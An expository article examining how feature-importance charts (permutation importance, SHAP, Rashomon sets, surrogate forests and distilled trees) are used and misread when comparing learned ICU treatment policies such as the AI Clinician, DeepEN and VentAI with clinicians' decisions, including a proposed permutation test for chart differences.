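Even with the same inputs, a model that predicts an action can give different importance scores from one that predicts a probability. In the example where 40% of decisions came from doctors who also treat high lactate, the forest predicted the majority's choice and gave lactate no importance. A model that correctly predicted a 40% chance of treatment for patients with normal pressure and high lactate would give lactate a permutation importance of 0.04 under squared error. This score is small, but it shows that lactate affects some of the decisions.

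Accurate probabilities are also essential for off-policy evaluation, which uses data produced by one policy to estimate how well another would do. A common method weights each patient's outcome by how much more likely the recorded treatments are under the learned policy than under the doctors'. The weight is the product of the probability ratios for all periods. If a model estimates the doctors' probability of the recorded action as 1% instead of the true 2% in ten periods, the patient's weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times too large before any averaging. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) found that inaccurate probabilities can make such evaluations highly inaccurate even in a simple navigation task.

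The AI Clinician's evaluation was sensitive to how the doctors' policy was modelled. The team kept the learned policy fixed and modelled the doctors' policy in 500 ways, each with a different clustering of the training data. The lower confidence bound for the learned policy exceeded the upper bound for the doctors' policy in 66.4% of these models. The remaining third did not show such a clear advantage, although the learned policy and the patients were the same. The team pointed out that their selection procedure would have discarded models with low estimates, but picking a favourable model does not make it a more accurate description of the doctors.

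## Differences produced by the importance method itself

Two random forests trained on the same labels will produce somewhat different importance charts. Jeter and colleagues attributed all the differences between the AI Clinician's charts to this randomness. They were wrong that the charts had to match, but randomness can still make charts differ. The two published charts are therefore evidence that doctors and the AI Clinician rely on different variables only if the charts differ more than two charts for the same policy would.

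The objection is stronger if it covers more than the forest's random steps, because a chart also depends on which patients are in the data, how many possible thresholds each variable has, how the variables are correlated, and which of several equally accurate models the program happens to fit.

### Refitting the same forest

Growing a forest involves random choices, and so does the shuffling used to compute permutation importance. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) therefore advises repeating the analysis with several random seeds, the starting values of the random number generator, before interpreting any scores. Fixing one seed makes a chart repeatable, but its scores still depend on which seed was chosen.

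Growing more trees reduces this noise. If a variable's score is an average over N trees, and the scores of single trees have a standard deviation of s for a given dataset, the average varies between seeds with a standard deviation of s/√N. With s = 0.05 and 500 trees, that is about 0.002, too small to see on most bar charts. *How Many Trees in a Random Forest?* (2026) gives the stability of importance scores as a reason to choose the number of trees carefully. If the forest's random steps were the only cause of the differences, a large enough forest would make them disappear.

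Adding more trees does not reduce the other source of variation, the sample of patients. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) measured this by training forests on 100 random selections of 80% of the cases in each of three datasets about students. In one dataset, the most important variable had an average score of 0.512 with a standard deviation of only 0.006. In a smaller one, the second and third variables averaged 0.073 and 0.064, with standard deviations of 0.030 and 0.016, so their order could easily reverse from one selection to the next. Entirely new samples would vary more, because any two of these selections shared about 80% of their cases.

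The AI Clinician study used data from thousands of patients, so the longest bars in its charts may well be stable. But four-hour records from the same patient resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of independent records would.

### Variables with many possible thresholds

The program tries every possible split of a variable and keeps the best, so a variable with many possible splits has more chances to separate the labels well by luck. Lactate, for example, allows hundreds of splits, while ventilator use (yes or no) allows only one. Impurity importance counts splits that work only by luck as if they were real.

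Strobl and colleagues tested impurity importance on simulated datasets of 120 cases. The target was "yes" or "no" with equal probability, independent of all five inputs. One input was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Over 1,000 simulations, impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous variable and those with many categories. When they made the two-category variable informative, with a "yes" target in 30% of cases in one category and 70% in the other, impurity importance still failed to identify it.

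Comparing two charts with the same inputs does not necessarily cancel this bias. Doctors sometimes treat similar patients differently, and a tree that keeps splitting until every leaf is pure has to separate those patients. Many of the extra splits will use variables such as lactate that separate the patients only by chance. A computed policy is consistent, so its tree needs fewer of these splits. An impurity chart could therefore make laboratory values look more important to doctors' decisions only because those decisions are less predictable.

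Permutation importance, which the AI Clinician's team used, does not have this bias on average. In the simulations, the scores of uninformative variables centred on zero, but they varied more for variables with many categories, so one of these could still come first by chance. The informative variable had the highest permutation score in 93% of the simulations with rates of 30% and 70%, but in only 19% with rates of 45% and 55%, about as often as if one of the five variables were picked at random. Researchers who prefer impurity importance because it is fast can use the corrected version in *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018), which does not favour variables with many categories.

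### Variables that carry the same information

Systolic, mean and diastolic blood pressure usually rise and fall together, so a forest can often use one in place of another. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, worked out what this does to permutation importance in a simple case. All variables and the target follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, the model is as good as possible, and the loss is the squared error. If two variables each have a correlation of τ with the target and c with each other, the importance of each is

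2 × (τ / (1 + c))²

With τ = 0.7, the score is 0.98 if the two variables are uncorrelated and 0.27 if their correlation is 0.9. With five such variables, all correlated at 0.9, each scores 0.05. A variable independent of these five, with a weaker correlation of 0.5 with the target, would score 0.50 and outrank them all. So adding a few more blood pressure columns to a dataset can make blood pressure look unimportant.

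Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, seem to have found the opposite. They simulated 2,000 cases in which the target was a weighted sum of ten variables plus a little noise, and gave two of the variables a correlation of 0.9. Forests and neural networks ranked these two above three others with the same weight, and often above one whose weight was 20% larger. Linear models ranked them correctly. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* also notes that earlier studies reached apparently different conclusions.

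The two results are compatible because the studies hold different things constant. Gregorutti and colleagues fix each variable's correlation with the target, so each variable's weight in the model shrinks as the two variables become more correlated. Hooker and Mentch fix the weights. In a perfect linear model, a variable's importance is twice its squared weight times its variance, which does not depend on the correlation between the variables. The inflated scores in their simulations come from the way forests and neural networks respond to shuffled cases.

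The main danger in comparing two importance charts is that importance can shift between similar variables. If systolic pressure predicts the doctors' decisions almost as well as mean pressure does, a few unusual patients can determine which of the two gets the higher importance score. Researchers can avoid this by shuffling all the blood pressure columns together and giving them a single score, which the definition used by Fisher and colleagues allows.

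### Patients who could not exist

Shuffling one variable breaks its connection with the others. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy means testing the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. In intensive care records, shuffling can give a patient a mean arterial pressure above the systolic pressure, which is impossible because the systolic pressure is the peak.

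The forest's training data contain no such patient. Each tree still assigns the shuffled patient to a leaf and predicts from the real patients in that leaf, who may resemble the shuffled patient in only one of the two pressures. The prediction can therefore change greatly even if the shuffled variable has no effect on the target. This can happen even when fidelity is high, because researchers normally measure fidelity on real patients.

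The problem is harder to check for doctors than for a computed policy. The AI Clinician matches any set of numbers to the nearest cluster centre and gives a recommendation, so researchers can compare its forest with the policy itself on shuffled patients. But no doctor has ever treated a patient whose mean blood pressure was above the systolic pressure, so there are no real decisions to compare with the doctors' forest for such patients.

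One remedy is to account for correlations between variables when shuffling them, as Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) do in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, predict each variable from the others and shuffle only the prediction errors, after converting the values to a scale that keeps the results within the observed range. They argue that SHAP needs a similar correction because it also tests the model on unrealistic combinations of values.

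These methods instead measure how much a variable adds to the information in the others. If two columns are exact copies, both score zero, even if the policy uses only those two columns.

### Equally accurate models

Different models can predict the same target about equally well while relying on different variables. Fisher and colleagues define a Rashomon set as all models of a chosen type whose average loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. *Model class reliance* is the range of a variable's importance across these models, from lowest to highest. If the maximum is low, no accurate model of this type relies much on the variable, and if the minimum is high, every accurate model of this type relies on it heavily.

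These ranges can help researchers compare two importance charts. Suppose the importance of lactate lies between 0.02 and 0.08 in all accurate models of the doctors' decisions, and between 0.15 and 0.30 in all accurate models of the learned policy. The choice of model then can't explain the difference between the charts, although sampling error still might. If the ranges overlap, a researcher may be able to make lactate look more important to either the doctors' decisions or the policy's by choosing among equally accurate forests.

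*Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) examines this risk, known as x-hacking, in H2O and AutoGluon, two programs that build and select models automatically. It measures the risk as one minus the largest share of near-best models that have the same variable among their most important. A score of 0.6 means that no variable is among the most important in more than 40% of the models. Across 28 datasets, the most important variables differed markedly more among H2O's near-best models than among AutoGluon's, so the risk also depends on the software.

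Even models of the same type can give very different rankings. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) trained 10,000 logistic models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, varying only the training sample and the penalty on large coefficients. Models with strong and weak penalties differed by 0.21 percentage points in average accuracy, yet one gene, HMGCS2, was among the 50 most important in 73 of 100 samples under strong penalties and in none under weak ones. The problem is probably worse in gene data, which contain far more variables than the AI Clinician's 48, but it also occurs with smaller sets of variables. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from 10,000 near-best trees. On a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical), the agreement was 0.71 for a diabetes dataset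 and −0.22 for a bank dataset.

### Two blood pressure readings that always agree

In the extreme case, two policies can have completely different importance profiles even though they choose the same action for every recorded patient. Suppose each patient has two blood pressure readings, one from a sensor in an artery and one from an arm cuff. Half of the patients have low pressure, and the two readings always agree. One policy gives a vasopressor if the arterial reading is low, and the other gives it if the cuff reading is low. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) illustrates a Rashomon set with a similar example, in which two variables are perfectly correlated and each of two models relies on a different one.

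Shuffling the arterial readings changes the first policy's action for half of the patients but never changes the second policy's action. This is consistent with the bound on the gap between two profiles, because the policies disagree on half of the shuffled patients even though they agree on all the real ones.

A surrogate classifier can't detect the difference, because the inputs and labels are identical for both policies. Suppose the forest has 501 trees, and each makes a single split on a randomly chosen reading. With one seed, 251 trees might use the arterial reading and 250 the cuff:

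| What is scored | Arterial reading | Cuff reading |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that uses the arterial reading | 0.50 | 0 |
| Policy that uses the cuff reading | 0 | 0.50 |
| Forest for either policy, averaged over its trees | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The same forest, scored by its majority vote | 0.50 | 0 |

The result in the last row depends on a single tree. When shuffling makes the two readings conflict, the 251 trees that use the arterial reading outvote the rest, so the cuff reading appears to have no importance. With another seed, most trees could use the cuff reading instead, which would reverse the chart. Averaging over the trees gives a stable result that describes neither policy.

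The policies would act differently if one of the devices failed, so the difference between them is real, but it does not appear in records where the devices always agree.

### A test against the same target

Researchers could test whether the gap between two charts is larger than noise would produce. The following procedure is a proposal that combines parts of existing methods:

1. Fix the patient records, input variables, forest settings, importance score and a measure of the distance between two profiles. Use patients whose records did not help to train the learned policy.
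2. Draw a random sample of patients with replacement, keeping each patient's whole stay together. Train a forest on the doctors' actions with a new seed, and calculate its importance profile on the patients left out of the sample. Do this ten times.
3. Do the same for the learned policy's recommendations, again with new samples and seeds.
4. Compare the average distance between profiles for different targets with the average distance between profiles for the same target:

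T = d(doctors, policy) − ½ × [d(doctors, doctors) + d(policy, policy)]

5. For each patient, toss a coin. On heads, exchange the doctors' actions and the policy's recommendations for the whole stay. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new labels, and do this for 199 rounds of coin tosses.

Suppose the doctors' charts differ from the policy's charts by 0.20 on average. If two charts for the doctors typically differ by 0.06 and two for the policy by 0.04, T is 0.15 and most of the difference comes from the targets. If charts for the same target also differ by about 0.20, T is close to zero and noise is enough to explain the difference.

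The coin tosses mix the two sides' labels in both columns, so the resulting values of T show how large it can become by chance. The p-value is (1 + k)/200, where k is the number of rounds in which T is at least as large as it is with the original labels. The test needs 4,000 forests, 20 for the original labels and 20 for each of the 199 rounds.

The closest precedent for the exchange is a test by Coleman, Peng and Mentch (2019), in *Scalable and Efficient Hypothesis Testing with Random Forests*. They train one forest on the original data and another with a variable shuffled, then exchange trees between the forests at random to test whether chance could explain the difference in accuracy. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) permutes labels repeatedly and records the highest importance score of any variable each time. A researcher could similarly record the largest gap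 between two bars in each round, to check whether a striking difference in one variable is larger than the largest gap chance would be likely to produce among several dozen variables.

How much two explanations appear to disagree depends on the distance used to compare them. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, repeatedly explained the same predictions while changing either the model's training seed or SHAP's sampling seed, and compared the disagreement with that among randomly generated explanations. Disagreement in the size of the scores almost never exceeded the random baseline, but disagreement about which three variables ranked highest exceeded it in 24% to 49% of comparisons for one type of neural network, depending on the dataset. Since readers of a bar chart mostly look at the longest bars, the test should include a distance based on ranks as well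 as one based on scores.

Coleman and colleagues caution that permutation tests are exact for testing whether two distributions are equal, but not necessarily valid for more general hypotheses, such as equal averages. The coin tosses are justified if the two columns of labels are interchangeable, which is a stronger assumption than equal importance profiles. The cautious clinicians and the learned policy in the earlier both-or-either example have equal profiles, but their labels are not interchangeable, so the test might not have its nominal error rate there. A low p-value also doesn't show why the charts differ, since the doctors' inconsistency or a difference in treatment rates could be enough.

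Neither side in 2019 reported a comparison of this kind. Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician with 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, but they did not report training several forests on the same labels. The AI Clinician's team pointed to the different targets but did not measure how much of the difference between the charts was noise. The two published charts can't settle the question either, because they allow one comparison between targets and none between forests trained on the same target. The exchange therefore left untested the empirical claim that the differences were "purely an artifact" of the random forest.

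## How published studies have read matching and differing profiles

Since the AI Clinician appeared, researchers have drawn importance profiles for learned policies in several other areas of medicine. They rarely discuss whether a policy's profile should match the doctors'. They often conclude that a policy is clinically sensible if the two profiles share their leading variables, and that it uses information doctors neglect if its profile contains other variables. Either conclusion may be right in a given case, but if a researcher accepts both, few possible profiles would count against a policy.

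### Overlap as good sense, breadth as superiority

*Optimal discharge of patients from intensive care* (Lejarza, Calvert and colleagues, 2021) drew both conclusions from one pair of charts. Its policy decides every 12 hours whether a patient should stay in intensive care or leave. Like the AI Clinician, it uses MIMIC-III records grouped by k-means clustering, here into 400 states. Each extra 12 hours in intensive care has a cost, and so does a discharge after which the patient dies or returns to intensive care within 30 days. Policy iteration finds the decisions with the lowest expected total cost.

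The team compared the policy with the doctors using the two-classifier method and the full set of patient variables. They replaced each forest with 100 gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees added one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They scored the variables by impurity importance and repeated the procedure on 50 random splits of the data to get error bars for the charts.

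They also reported how well the classifiers performed, which few such studies do. The median AUC was 0.937 for the policy and 0.920 for the doctors. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen period that ended in discharge than to one that did not. It does not measure how often the classifier's decisions match the policy's.

Several of the variables that mattered most for the doctors also ranked high for the policy, which the team took as evidence that the policy is interpretable. The policy's profile also covered many more variables than the doctors' did. According to the article, this wider range lets the policy recognise patients at high risk of an unsuccessful discharge, which makes it better than the doctors' policy.

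A separate evaluation provides the evidence that the policy is better. With the cost settings used for the charts, the share of unsuccessful discharges fell by an estimated 2.83 percentage points, while the average stay grew by 2.4 days. The charts don't link that result to the number of variables. Clustering spreads importance over many variables whether or not they improve decisions, so the policy's profile would probably have been broad anyway.

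The charts also did not show a fault that the team found by applying the policy to patients who had died in hospital. The policy would have discharged some of them during a brief improvement, before they rapidly deteriorated.

In *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023) read their charts in much the same way. Their policy decides, second by second, whether to ventilate a patient who is waking from general anaesthesia. They trained it on records from a hospital in Seoul, then calculated SHAP values for the policy and for the clinicians on 2,146 held-out operations. Airway pressure ranked first in both charts. The team wrote that clinicians usually focused only on this variable, whereas the policy "comprehensively considered" others, such as how long the patient had gone without breathing.

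The clinicians' chart does not establish what they focused on. Ventilation changes the pressure in the airway, and the pressure input is an average over the last six seconds, so it partly reflects whether ventilation was on a moment ago. Clinicians rarely change their decision from one second to the next. A classifier could therefore predict their current action from the pressure even if they were watching the patient's chest and never looked at the reading.

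### Variables that the reward already contains

The time without breathing also matters to this policy because the reward penalises pauses in breathing longer than six seconds, and a policy trained to maximise the reward almost has to respond to them. The variable's importance therefore suggests that the training worked, but it is not independent evidence that the policy picked up something clinicians had missed.

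The same problem affects part of a more detailed recent comparison in *DeepEN* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which developed a policy for tube feeding in intensive care. Tan also led the 2026 sepsis study. Every four hours, the policy sets calories, protein and water each to one of four levels. The study used MIMIC-IV records of 11,378 patients, with 102 variables, 39 of which describe how fast another variable was changing. The reward depends mainly on survival, with smaller rewards for keeping glucose, phosphate and sodium near their targets.

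The team trained six random forests for the charts, to predict the levels of calories, protein and water under each of the two policies. They left out previous and cumulative feeding, which would predict the next level too easily, and measured permutation importance. The article does not report the forests' accuracy.

Body weight and the time since feeding began were the dominant variables for both policies, which the team called clinically expected. Urine output, creatinine, phosphate, sodium and the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure) had higher importance in DeepEN's charts than in the doctors'. The team concluded that DeepEN "moves beyond static weight-based heuristics". The team thus counted reliance on weight and time in DeepEN's favour where the doctors shared it, but against the doctors where they relied on little else.

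Phosphate and sodium are in the reward, so their importance is unsurprising. The prominence of urine output, creatinine and the shock index is more interesting because they are not in the reward. But DeepEN is also more consistent than doctors, which could by itself make weaker variables stand out more in its charts.

Even the importance of weight is less reassuring than it looks, because the forests predicted amounts already adjusted for body weight. If doctors gave every patient 25 kcal per kilogram a day, a patient's weight would not help predict that number. Weight helps when doctors give light and heavy patients similar total amounts. For example, 1,500 kcal is 30 kcal per kilogram for someone who weighs 50 kg but only 15 for someone who weighs 100 kg.

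The long bar for weight may therefore show that doctors did not fully adjust feeding to weight, which is nearly the opposite of the team's interpretation. Guidelines that set lower targets per kilogram for very heavy patients would also produce a long bar, and the chart doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Explaining a rule when it recommends treatment

Most hours in intensive care involve no change of treatment, so an importance score averaged over all of them may not describe the decisions that interest a doctor. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, avoided this by calculating SHAP values only for the moment when their learned rule recommends adding vasopressin. Patients in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, usually receive another vasopressor, norepinephrine, first.

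The team developed the rule with data on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, while doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower median norepinephrine dose, 0.20 instead of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

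The four most important variables were the time since shock began, the SOFA score (a measure of organ failure), the norepinephrine dose and lactate. The team draw few direct conclusions from this ranking, but they suggest in the discussion that the rule may improve outcomes partly because it emphasizes clinical data differently than clinicians do. Testing this would require a profile for the clinicians, which the main article does not include.

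All of the top four variables except the time since shock began are also in the reward. Mean arterial pressure is in the reward but not among the top four, although guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when pressure stays too low despite norepinephrine. Its absence could be a fault, or it could be explained by the norepinephrine dose, which doctors raise to maintain blood pressure and which therefore already reflects how hard the pressure is to maintain. The ranking is compatible with both explanations.

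Another result in the same article shows why sensible variables are weak evidence of a good policy. The team tested three simple rules for starting vasopressin:

- when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L
- when the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute
- when mean arterial pressure is below 65 mm Hg at least 12 hours after shock began

These rules use three of the learned rule's four leading variables. Yet treatment that followed them was associated with significantly higher odds of death than the clinicians' own decisions, while treatment that followed the learned rule was associated with lower odds (odds ratio 0.81). If these associations reflect real effects, the learned rule is better because of how it uses the variables, including the thresholds and combinations. A ranking of the variables does not contain that information.

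Looking only at the moments when the rule recommends the drug also has a drawback, because it leaves out patients for whom the rule never does. Suppose a rule recommends vasopressin whenever the norepinephrine dose is high, unless the patient has a certain heart condition. Half of the patients have a high dose, and one in ten has the heart condition regardless of dose, so the rule's expected output is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

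For a patient with a high dose and the heart condition, the SHAP value of the heart condition is −0.675, because it alone prevents the recommendation. But this patient is not in the chart, because the rule recommends nothing for them. For the patients in the chart, the absence of the heart condition has a value of only 0.075, compared with 0.475 for the high dose, so a reader could easily overlook the one variable that stops treatment.

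### Overlap that training produces

A policy's decisions can resemble the doctors' because its developers trained it to imitate them. The training objective for Guo and colleagues' coronary heart disease model weighted expected return at 40% and imitation of the doctors' prescriptions at 60%. The model could recommend any of 500 drugs each day.

Six of the ten most important variables were the same in both charts: heart rhythm, white blood cell count, urine output, platelet count, age and a score for level of consciousness. The other four in the doctors' chart were weight, creatinine, urea nitrogen and ionised calcium, while those in the model's chart were haemoglobin, albumin, a measure of clotting time and lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that damaged tissue releases. The team concluded that both policies were clinically interpretable and relied mainly on sensible parameters. The AI Clinician's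 team had reached almost exactly the same conclusion.

Imitation alone could explain much of this overlap. The team also added up the scores of heart rhythm's 25 subtypes, which gave it an advantage in both charts. The profiles were similar even though the overlap between the two sets of prescribed drugs was only 0.311. The article does not report how accurately the forests predicted either set.

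The team could have made a more informative comparison, because they had also trained a version that maximised the expected return without imitating doctors. It recommended an average of 230 drugs per patient per day, ten times as many as doctors prescribed, and its overlap with their prescriptions was 0.034. The team called this obviously unreasonable but did not publish a profile for that version. If heart rhythm, urine output and age had ranked highest in its profile too, their high ranking would have been little evidence for the version the team preferred.

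Training can also increase overlap less directly. DeepEN's algorithm lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the records, which keeps the policy closer to what doctors did. Some of the similarity between its importance profiles and the doctors' therefore results from this adjustment, and isn't evidence that the algorithm independently reached the same medical conclusions.

### Profiles for different rewards

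If a profile reveals a policy's objective, policies with different rewards should have different profiles. *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) provides some early evidence on this. The study used 707 admissions from MIMIC-III and 13 variables to train policies that decide every ten minutes whether a patient should be on a ventilator and which of four levels of the sedative propofol to give.

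The reward was a weighted sum of seven parts, such as stable vital signs and a penalty for time on the ventilator. One policy used equal weights, and three used random weights. For a fifth policy, the team used inverse reinforcement learning to infer weights under which the doctors' recorded decisions would make sense.

The profiles differed considerably. Age, heart rate and breathing rate ranked highest for the policies with equal and inferred weights. For all three policies with random weights, the top three included the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. Yu and colleagues do not say how they calculated the scores, which may have come from the boosted trees that estimated Q. They report no profile for a classifier trained on the doctors' actions.

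They discounted the three profiles with oxygen ranked first because those policies had learned slowly and unstably, although they also report that the methods converged after about 40 rounds of training. Another reason for doubt was that the three policies matched the doctors' combined decisions on ventilation and sedation in only 14% to 24% of cases, compared with about 54% for the other two. But a policy that differs from doctors may still be good, so low agreement does not show that its profile is wrong.

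The two similar profiles came from policies with different weights. One policy used inferred weights, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.28, and the other used equal weights of about 0.14. Yu and colleagues were surprised that such different weights produced such similar performance. From the inferred weights, they concluded that doctors care most about stable vital signs and the time spent on the ventilator. Yet the policy with equal weights matched the doctors' decisions 53.5% of the time, almost as often as the policy with inferred weights, at 53.9%. Neither the profiles nor the agreement rates give much reason to prefer one account of the doctors' goals to the other.

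The newer sepsis study by Tan and colleagues is better designed for such a comparison. They trained all policies with the same algorithm, network and settings, and varied only the reward. One reward came from a language model, which used discharge summaries to score each patient's course from 1 (death after a rapid and possibly avoidable decline) to 5 (good recovery). Researchers could attribute differences between the profiles of such policies to the reward if they also repeated the training to measure how much the profiles vary by chance.

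### Which charts would count against a policy

Studies sometimes use a variable that looks out of place as an argument for the policy. Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, built VentAI, which chooses three ventilator settings: the volume of each breath, the pressure left in the lungs after breathing out, and the share of oxygen. They used 11,943 episodes of ventilation from MIMIC-III and clustered 44 variables into 650 states.

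The VentAI team measured each variable's importance to VentAI's choices by how much a random forest's squared error rose on out-of-bag cases. Depending on the setting, 14 to 19 variables made up 80% of the total importance, which the team described as a holistic view of the patient. The main article has no equivalent chart for the doctors' choices.

Prothrombin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot, was the second most influential variable. The team pointed to a known association between clotting problems and lung injury, and presented the finding as an example of how an algorithm can take less familiar factors into account. But this association does not show that a doctor should change the ventilator settings because a patient's blood clots slowly. Prothrombin time was one of the variables that defined the clusters, which is enough for it to influence the recommendations. With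 the same argument, one could cite almost any laboratory value with a known link to severe illness in the policy's favour.

A profile led by the patient's record number or by random numbers would still expose a serious fault. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes a check using random numbers. Before evaluating any policies, the researchers added a pure noise variable to their data and confirmed that it received the lowest importance score. This is a real test because it could have failed, but passing it shows only that the clinical variables contain more information than noise does.

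A sensible variable at the top of an importance chart may be only weak evidence that a policy is good, while an absurd one can be strong evidence that it is bad. Suppose, for illustration, that sensible variables top the chart for 95% of good policies and 80% of bad ones, and that half of all policies are good. A sensible chart then raises the chance that a policy is good from 50% to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%, while a chart topped by an absurd variable lowers it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%.

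The true rates are unknown, but bad policies probably often produce importance charts that look sensible. Researchers choose the inputs for their medical relevance, so whichever variable ranks first is likely to seem reasonable. Guo and colleagues took their inputs from guidelines, handbooks and earlier research on heart disease, and Peine and colleagues chose theirs partly on clinical evidence.

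A check is more convincing if researchers decide beforehand what would count as a bad result. Carey, McInerney and colleagues (2022) did this in *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Maternal Sepsis Treatment*, when they examined whether an existing type of sepsis policy suited patients who were pregnant or had recently been pregnant. Some measurements, such as the white blood cell count, have a different normal range in pregnancy, so the team reasoned that a policy relying heavily on them would be more likely to work badly for these patients.

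They rebuilt the policy with MIMIC-III data and compared its recommendations for 74 of these patients with those for 370 others of similar age and the same sex. To build the importance profile, they created ten models with the same framework and used random forests to score the variables for each. They charted each variable's average score and its range over the ten runs, next to a chart for the doctors as a benchmark.

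The ranges overlapped so much that variables within large parts of the ranking could have changed places. The top group included gender, an odd basis for a vasopressor dose. Carey and colleagues concluded that the method was not a useful evaluation tool in this situation. Yet at the end of the article, they give the absence of "risky features ranking highly" as one reason to consider the policy consistent for pregnant and non-pregnant patients. If the ranking is too unstable to use for evaluation, it can't support that conclusion either. The comparison of recommended doses is better evidence, but as the team acknowledge, 74 patients are too few for a firm conclusion.

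Most of the other teams could also have drawn a chart capable of contradicting their interpretation, using data or models they already had:

| Study | Favourable interpretation | Chart that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lejarza and colleagues | A broader profile helps the policy make better discharge decisions | An equally broad profile for a policy that assigns "stay" or "leave" to each state at random |
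| Lee and colleagues | The policy considers more variables than clinicians do | An equally broad profile for clinicians in the seconds when they switched ventilation on or off |
| Tan and colleagues, on tube feeding | The policy goes beyond rules based on weight | An equally broad profile for a neural network trained only to imitate doctors |

The random discharge policy would have no medical merit, but its decisions would still depend on the variables that separate the 400 states. Lejarza and colleagues evaluated two random policies, but these made a new random choice for each decision, so no patient variable could have predicted their choices. The tube-feeding team had already trained the imitating network as a baseline. It is as consistent as DeepEN but was not trained to maximise a reward, so an equally broad profile would suggest that DeepEN's breadth comes from consistency rather than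 better treatment decisions.

Kalimouttou and colleagues used a similar control for their mortality result, but not for their SHAP values. They tested whether following the rule was associated with dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, which no treatment should affect, and found no significant association. For a policy rewarded only for survival, such as VentAI, a comparable control would be to randomly shuffle outcomes among patients, retrain the policy and redraw the chart. If prothrombin time still ranked second, its rank would not depend on which ventilator settings helped patients survive.

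## What can be learned by testing the agent itself

The importance profiles described so far come from a stand-in for the policy, but researchers usually have the policy itself too. They can run it on a patient's data, change one value in the data and run it again. If the policy is a neural network, they can also change numbers inside the network. A program that acts on a learned policy is usually called an *agent*, whether it recommends doses or plays a video game.

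Such tests can support different claims, and each claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A surrogate predicts the agent's actions | Agreement on cases that did not help to fit the surrogate, with separate figures for rare and dangerous cases |
| The agent's actions change when an input changes | The agent's own actions before and after the change, with the other inputs held fixed |
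| A particular computation inside the agent produces the action | A change to that computation alone, and a correct prediction of how behaviour will change |

Evidence for one claim does not establish the others. In the earlier example with two blood pressure readings that always agree, a forest could predict both policies perfectly without showing which reading either policy used. Changing only one reading would show which one each policy used, but not how the policy turns that reading into a dose.

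### Distilling a policy into a decision tree

Distillation means training a simple model on the outputs of a complex one. Here, the simple model is a decision tree trained on the agent's actions. It uses the same labels as a surrogate forest, but people can read a small tree directly, without an importance score.

In *From Black Box to Bedside* (2025), Lan, Yu and Charles trained deep Q-networks for sepsis treatment on MIMIC-III records. These neural networks estimate Q for every available action. The basic network's agreement with clinicians was 0.231. A version that also learned to imitate the recorded treatment reached 0.906, and its estimated value was no lower. They then distilled the policies into shallow trees in three ways, all with fidelity of at least 0.998.

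Agreement with clinicians rose before any tree existed, so the rise came from the imitation and is not evidence about distillation. The fidelity figure is evidence about both the trees and the networks. If a shallow tree can match a network in 99.8% of cases, the network's policy must be quite simple for the patients in the records.

The remaining 0.2% could still matter. The AI Clinician has 750 states, so an average state holds about 0.13% of the records. A tree could give the wrong dose for every patient in one such state and still have a fidelity above 0.998. Errors are likely to be concentrated in rare states, because a tree that makes four comparisons per patient has at most 16 leaves. An average leaf would have to cover dozens of the 750 states, and a split that corrects only 0.13% of cases is rarely the best one available.

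The state Komorowski examined in detail, where the AI Clinician recommended high doses of both drugs, shows why this is a problem. A shallow tree would probably have given these patients the same recommendation as others with high blood pressure. Someone reading the tree would have seen a sensible rule and missed the agent's strange recommendation.

Small error rates also add up over a stay. A three-day stay contains 18 four-hour periods. If errors were independent, a surrogate with 94% fidelity would differ from the agent at least once in 67% of such stays, and one with 99.8% fidelity in 3.5%. Some of these differences reduce the reward far more than others. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) therefore fits the tree to collect as much reward as possible instead of copying as many actions as possible. The resulting tree may be a better policy than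 the most faithful tree, but it may describe the network less accurately.

If a readable tree performs as well as the network, there is little reason to keep the network. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that a decision tree is essentially its own explanation, whereas a surrogate's fidelity is only agreement with another black box. Once the tree makes the recommendations, its path for a patient is the computation that produces the dose, and fidelity to the old network no longer matters. Researchers would have to evaluate the tree as a policy, because its different choices can lead patients into states that the network would have avoided. They should also look at the cases where the two disagree, which make up 0.2% of the records, few enough for a clinician to review.

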